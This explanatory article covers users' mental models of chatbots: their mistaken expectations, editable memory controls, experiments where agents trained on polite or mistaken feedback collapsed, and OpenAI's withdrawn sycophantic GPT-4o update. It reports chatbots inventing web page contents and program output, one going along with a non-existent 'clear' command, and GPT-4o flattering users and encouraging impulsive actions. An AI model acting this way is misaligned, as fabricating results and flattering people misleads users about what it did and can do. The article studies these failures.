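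Most of these people expected the chatbot to open a web page (221 conversations), do exact calculations (85), run code (84) or produce something other than text (62). In eight conversations, the user expected it to remember an earlier session. One person wrote, "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", and became frustrated when it didn't know the background.

In five conversations, the user tried to erase the chat's contents by typing a command such as "clear". No such command existed, and the earlier messages remained in the conversation. The chatbot never pointed this out, and in one case it replied "Understood!" A user who believed the reset had worked could have mistaken the next answer for a fresh attempt when the model was still working from the old instructions.

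The chatbot often hid other mistakes in the same way. It explicitly said it lacked an ability in only about a quarter of the conversations about web pages and just over a third of those about running code. In other cases it invented the contents of a page or the output of a program. Requests to read a web page came from 144 internet addresses (a rough stand-in for individual users), and 26 of them were used to make such requests in more than one conversation. Nobody who asked for an image appeared to do so again in a later conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people learn from a failure they can see, and that a missing picture is more obvious than an invented summary. They add that people who didn't get their picture may have stopped using the site.

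The researchers inferred these beliefs from people's requests, but some people may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in their homework. The findings also come from one website, and many chatbots can now search the web, run code and recall earlier chats, so an expectation that was mistaken there may be correct elsewhere. Requests would rarely reveal the opposite mistake of not realising that a chatbot has kept something.

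### Memories that people can read and edit

Users of the main chatbots can now see at least some of what the chatbot has stored. Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, and Anthropic says the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. Users can read, change or delete each topic, and a change applies to every later conversation. ChatGPT and Gemini show a summary that users can correct. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, such as an earlier chat or a saved memory, so that users can look for the cause of an odd answer.

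In principle, this gives people the kind of editable explanation that EluciDebug's users had. Alice could find that the chatbot had noted the wrong folder for budget emails and correct the note without knowing anything about weights or training. But OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details and that the sources may not include everything that shaped a reply, so a person could correct every line of the summary and still get an answer based on something the summary didn't show.

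The controls can also mislead users. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the chatbot less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete it. Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory that came from it. To remove the memory completely, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat, along with any copies in files or connected apps.

What someone learns from one chatbot may not apply to another. Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want to stop that chat from personalising their answers. With Claude, deleting a chat leaves the related memories in place. Claude's previous memory system summarised conversations every 24 hours and dropped deleted ones from the summary. A user who had correctly understood that system would now be wrong about both when a memory forms and how to delete it.

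Storing a correction also doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will follow it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, a large improvement that still leaves many failures. Someone who sees no effect from a preference might conclude that ChatGPT never saved it, and enter it again. As with Instagram's list of interests, users who can read and edit a profile may still be unable to control what it does.

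The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to review, edit, delete and categorise memories. Some earlier systems let people edit a chatbot's memory by hand or arrange it visually, but Zhang and colleagues say that studies of these systems did not examine users' mental models in depth. Editable memory could plausibly help people understand what a chatbot has learned, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

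### A shopping agent that learned from polite failures

Few people fill in a form to say what a chatbot got wrong, but many react in their next message. Developers would like to train on these reactions. In earlier work cited in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a chatbot extracted new training examples from its own conversations. The paper also cites a study of machine translation in which users' indirect signals were more useful than their star ratings. Kongsilp's experiments examine what happens when a model trains on such reactions every night for weeks.

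The agent was a small language model, Qwen3 0.6B, that shopped in a simulated online store. Each day it attempted 30 requests, and a simulated user reacted in words to each attempt. Another small model, which Kongsilp calls the feedback sense, classified each reaction using only the request and the user's words, not what the agent had done. If it classified the reaction as approval, the attempt became a training example for that night. Every morning the agent was tested on 50 requests it never trained on and scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched them.

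In the experiment with realistic users, a program chose each user's behavior, based partly on whether the purchase had succeeded, and Google's Gemini wrote what the user said. Some users gave clear thanks or complaints, while others were vague, moved on without comment or gave up politely. Kongsilp ran the agent five times for 14 days. Two runs reached 55 and 57, not far below the average of 62 for agents that trained only on purchases that had really succeeded. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on day 1 and never recovered.

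One of the requests that led to this was for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60:

1. The agent looked around the shop but bought nothing.
2. The simulated user gave up and wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!"
3. The feedback sense gave this reaction 100, its highest score, with a confidence of 0.92.
4. The failed attempt became a training example, so that night's training made the agent more likely to repeat its steps, which did not include a purchase.
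5. The next day the agent completed even fewer purchases. Most of the attempts it could now learn from were failures, and every polite reaction to one of them could reinforce the problem.

A single mistake could do this because the agent learned from at most six attempts on its first night, and each step counted as a separate training example. A successful purchase took three or four steps, but an attempt without a purchase usually ran to the 15-step limit. One such failure and two three-step successes would therefore produce 21 examples, 15 of them from the failure. Each night's training also repeated recent examples, so the early failures stayed in use. In the three runs that collapsed, 96% to 100% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures.

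Two of five runs still collapsed even when each attempt had the same weight and the agent waited for five attempts before training. The first night seems to have mattered most. Across the experiments that used some version of the feedback sense in this shop, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. This comparison is more convincing than the overall correlation between bad examples and poor results, because an agent that has already collapsed can produce only bad examples.

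The learner misread what the simulated users wrote. The program controlling those users knew whether the purchase had succeeded, so the experiment isn't evidence about human misunderstanding. A person who wrote the same words would be giving thanks or ending the conversation, just as the dog owners were commenting on a step when they gave praise. Saying "you haven't bought anything" would probably have prevented the mistake, but people would need a reason to be so blunt with something that had tried to help.

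Besides politeness, letting agents judge their own attempts can be a danger. In the same experiment, agents that did this while seeing the user's words rose to an average of 48 by day 3, then fell to 15 by day 14.

### Waiting for a clear verdict

Kongsilp then changed the feedback sense so that it first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It no longer counted sarcasm, silence or thanks for trying. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it wrongly classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

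Four of five new runs reached scores of 53 to 60 by day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one polite give-up on the first night. The other four also declined over the following weeks, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the true results. Kongsilp doesn't know whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline, since agents in an earlier experiment had learned from even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks.

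Using a larger model to classify reactions does not necessarily solve the problem. Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that supplied labels for training the feedback sense, classified half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had written them itself. Kongsilp did not test stronger models as judges.

The agents were also very small, and they mainly learned to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something in only 19% of test tasks. A more capable model might not lose such a basic skill after one bad night of training.

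### Customers who didn't know the task had failed

The shop's simulated users reacted to the true result. In another experiment, the agent worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that the customers, played by Gemini, couldn't see. One customer asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer ended by saying "C'est parfait" and thanking it, and the failure became a training example.

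This time the feedback sense had classified the reaction correctly, but the customer was wrong about the result. About 80% of the conversations the agents learned from were failures. After 30 days, the larger of the experiment's two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of its test tasks on average, down from 23%.

This is closer to the uninformed feedback that Teso and colleagues warn about, although the simulated customers were wrong about the result rather than about how the agent learns. An accurate mental model of the learner would not have helped them unless they could also check the agent's work. But the experiment doesn't isolate the harm from their feedback. Agents trained only on true successes also got worse, falling from 23% to 13%, and Kongsilp ran no agents without training for comparison. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not significant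 (p = 0.12). The harm is clearest on airline tasks, where agents trained on customers' reactions ended at 2% and agents trained on true successes ended at 35%.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Ratings from ChatGPT users had contributed to this behaviour.

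OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response on things like correctness, safety and whether users like it. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The weight given to each signal can decide which response scores higher overall. Suppose an honest reply to someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

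| Weight of main signal and of ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Nobody's opinion of either reply has changed between the two rows. Giving ratings more weight is enough to make the model favour flattery.

OpenAI believes something like this happened. It says the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

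The episode shows that feedback can mislead a learner, but OpenAI did not measure users' mental models, so we cannot tell whether users' misunderstanding caused the problem. People who clicked thumbs-up may have accurately reported that they liked a reply. Some might have rated replies differently if they had known that their ratings could shape a model for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, but this is speculation. OpenAI chose to turn those ratings into a reward and decided how much weight to give it.

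Late on Sunday, April 27, two days after the update had reached everyone, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This reduced much of the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Testing before the release had missed the problem partly because it relied on similar feedback. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between responses and how they used the product. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers, who knew how the company wanted the model to behave and had spent a lot of time with it, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released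 the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".
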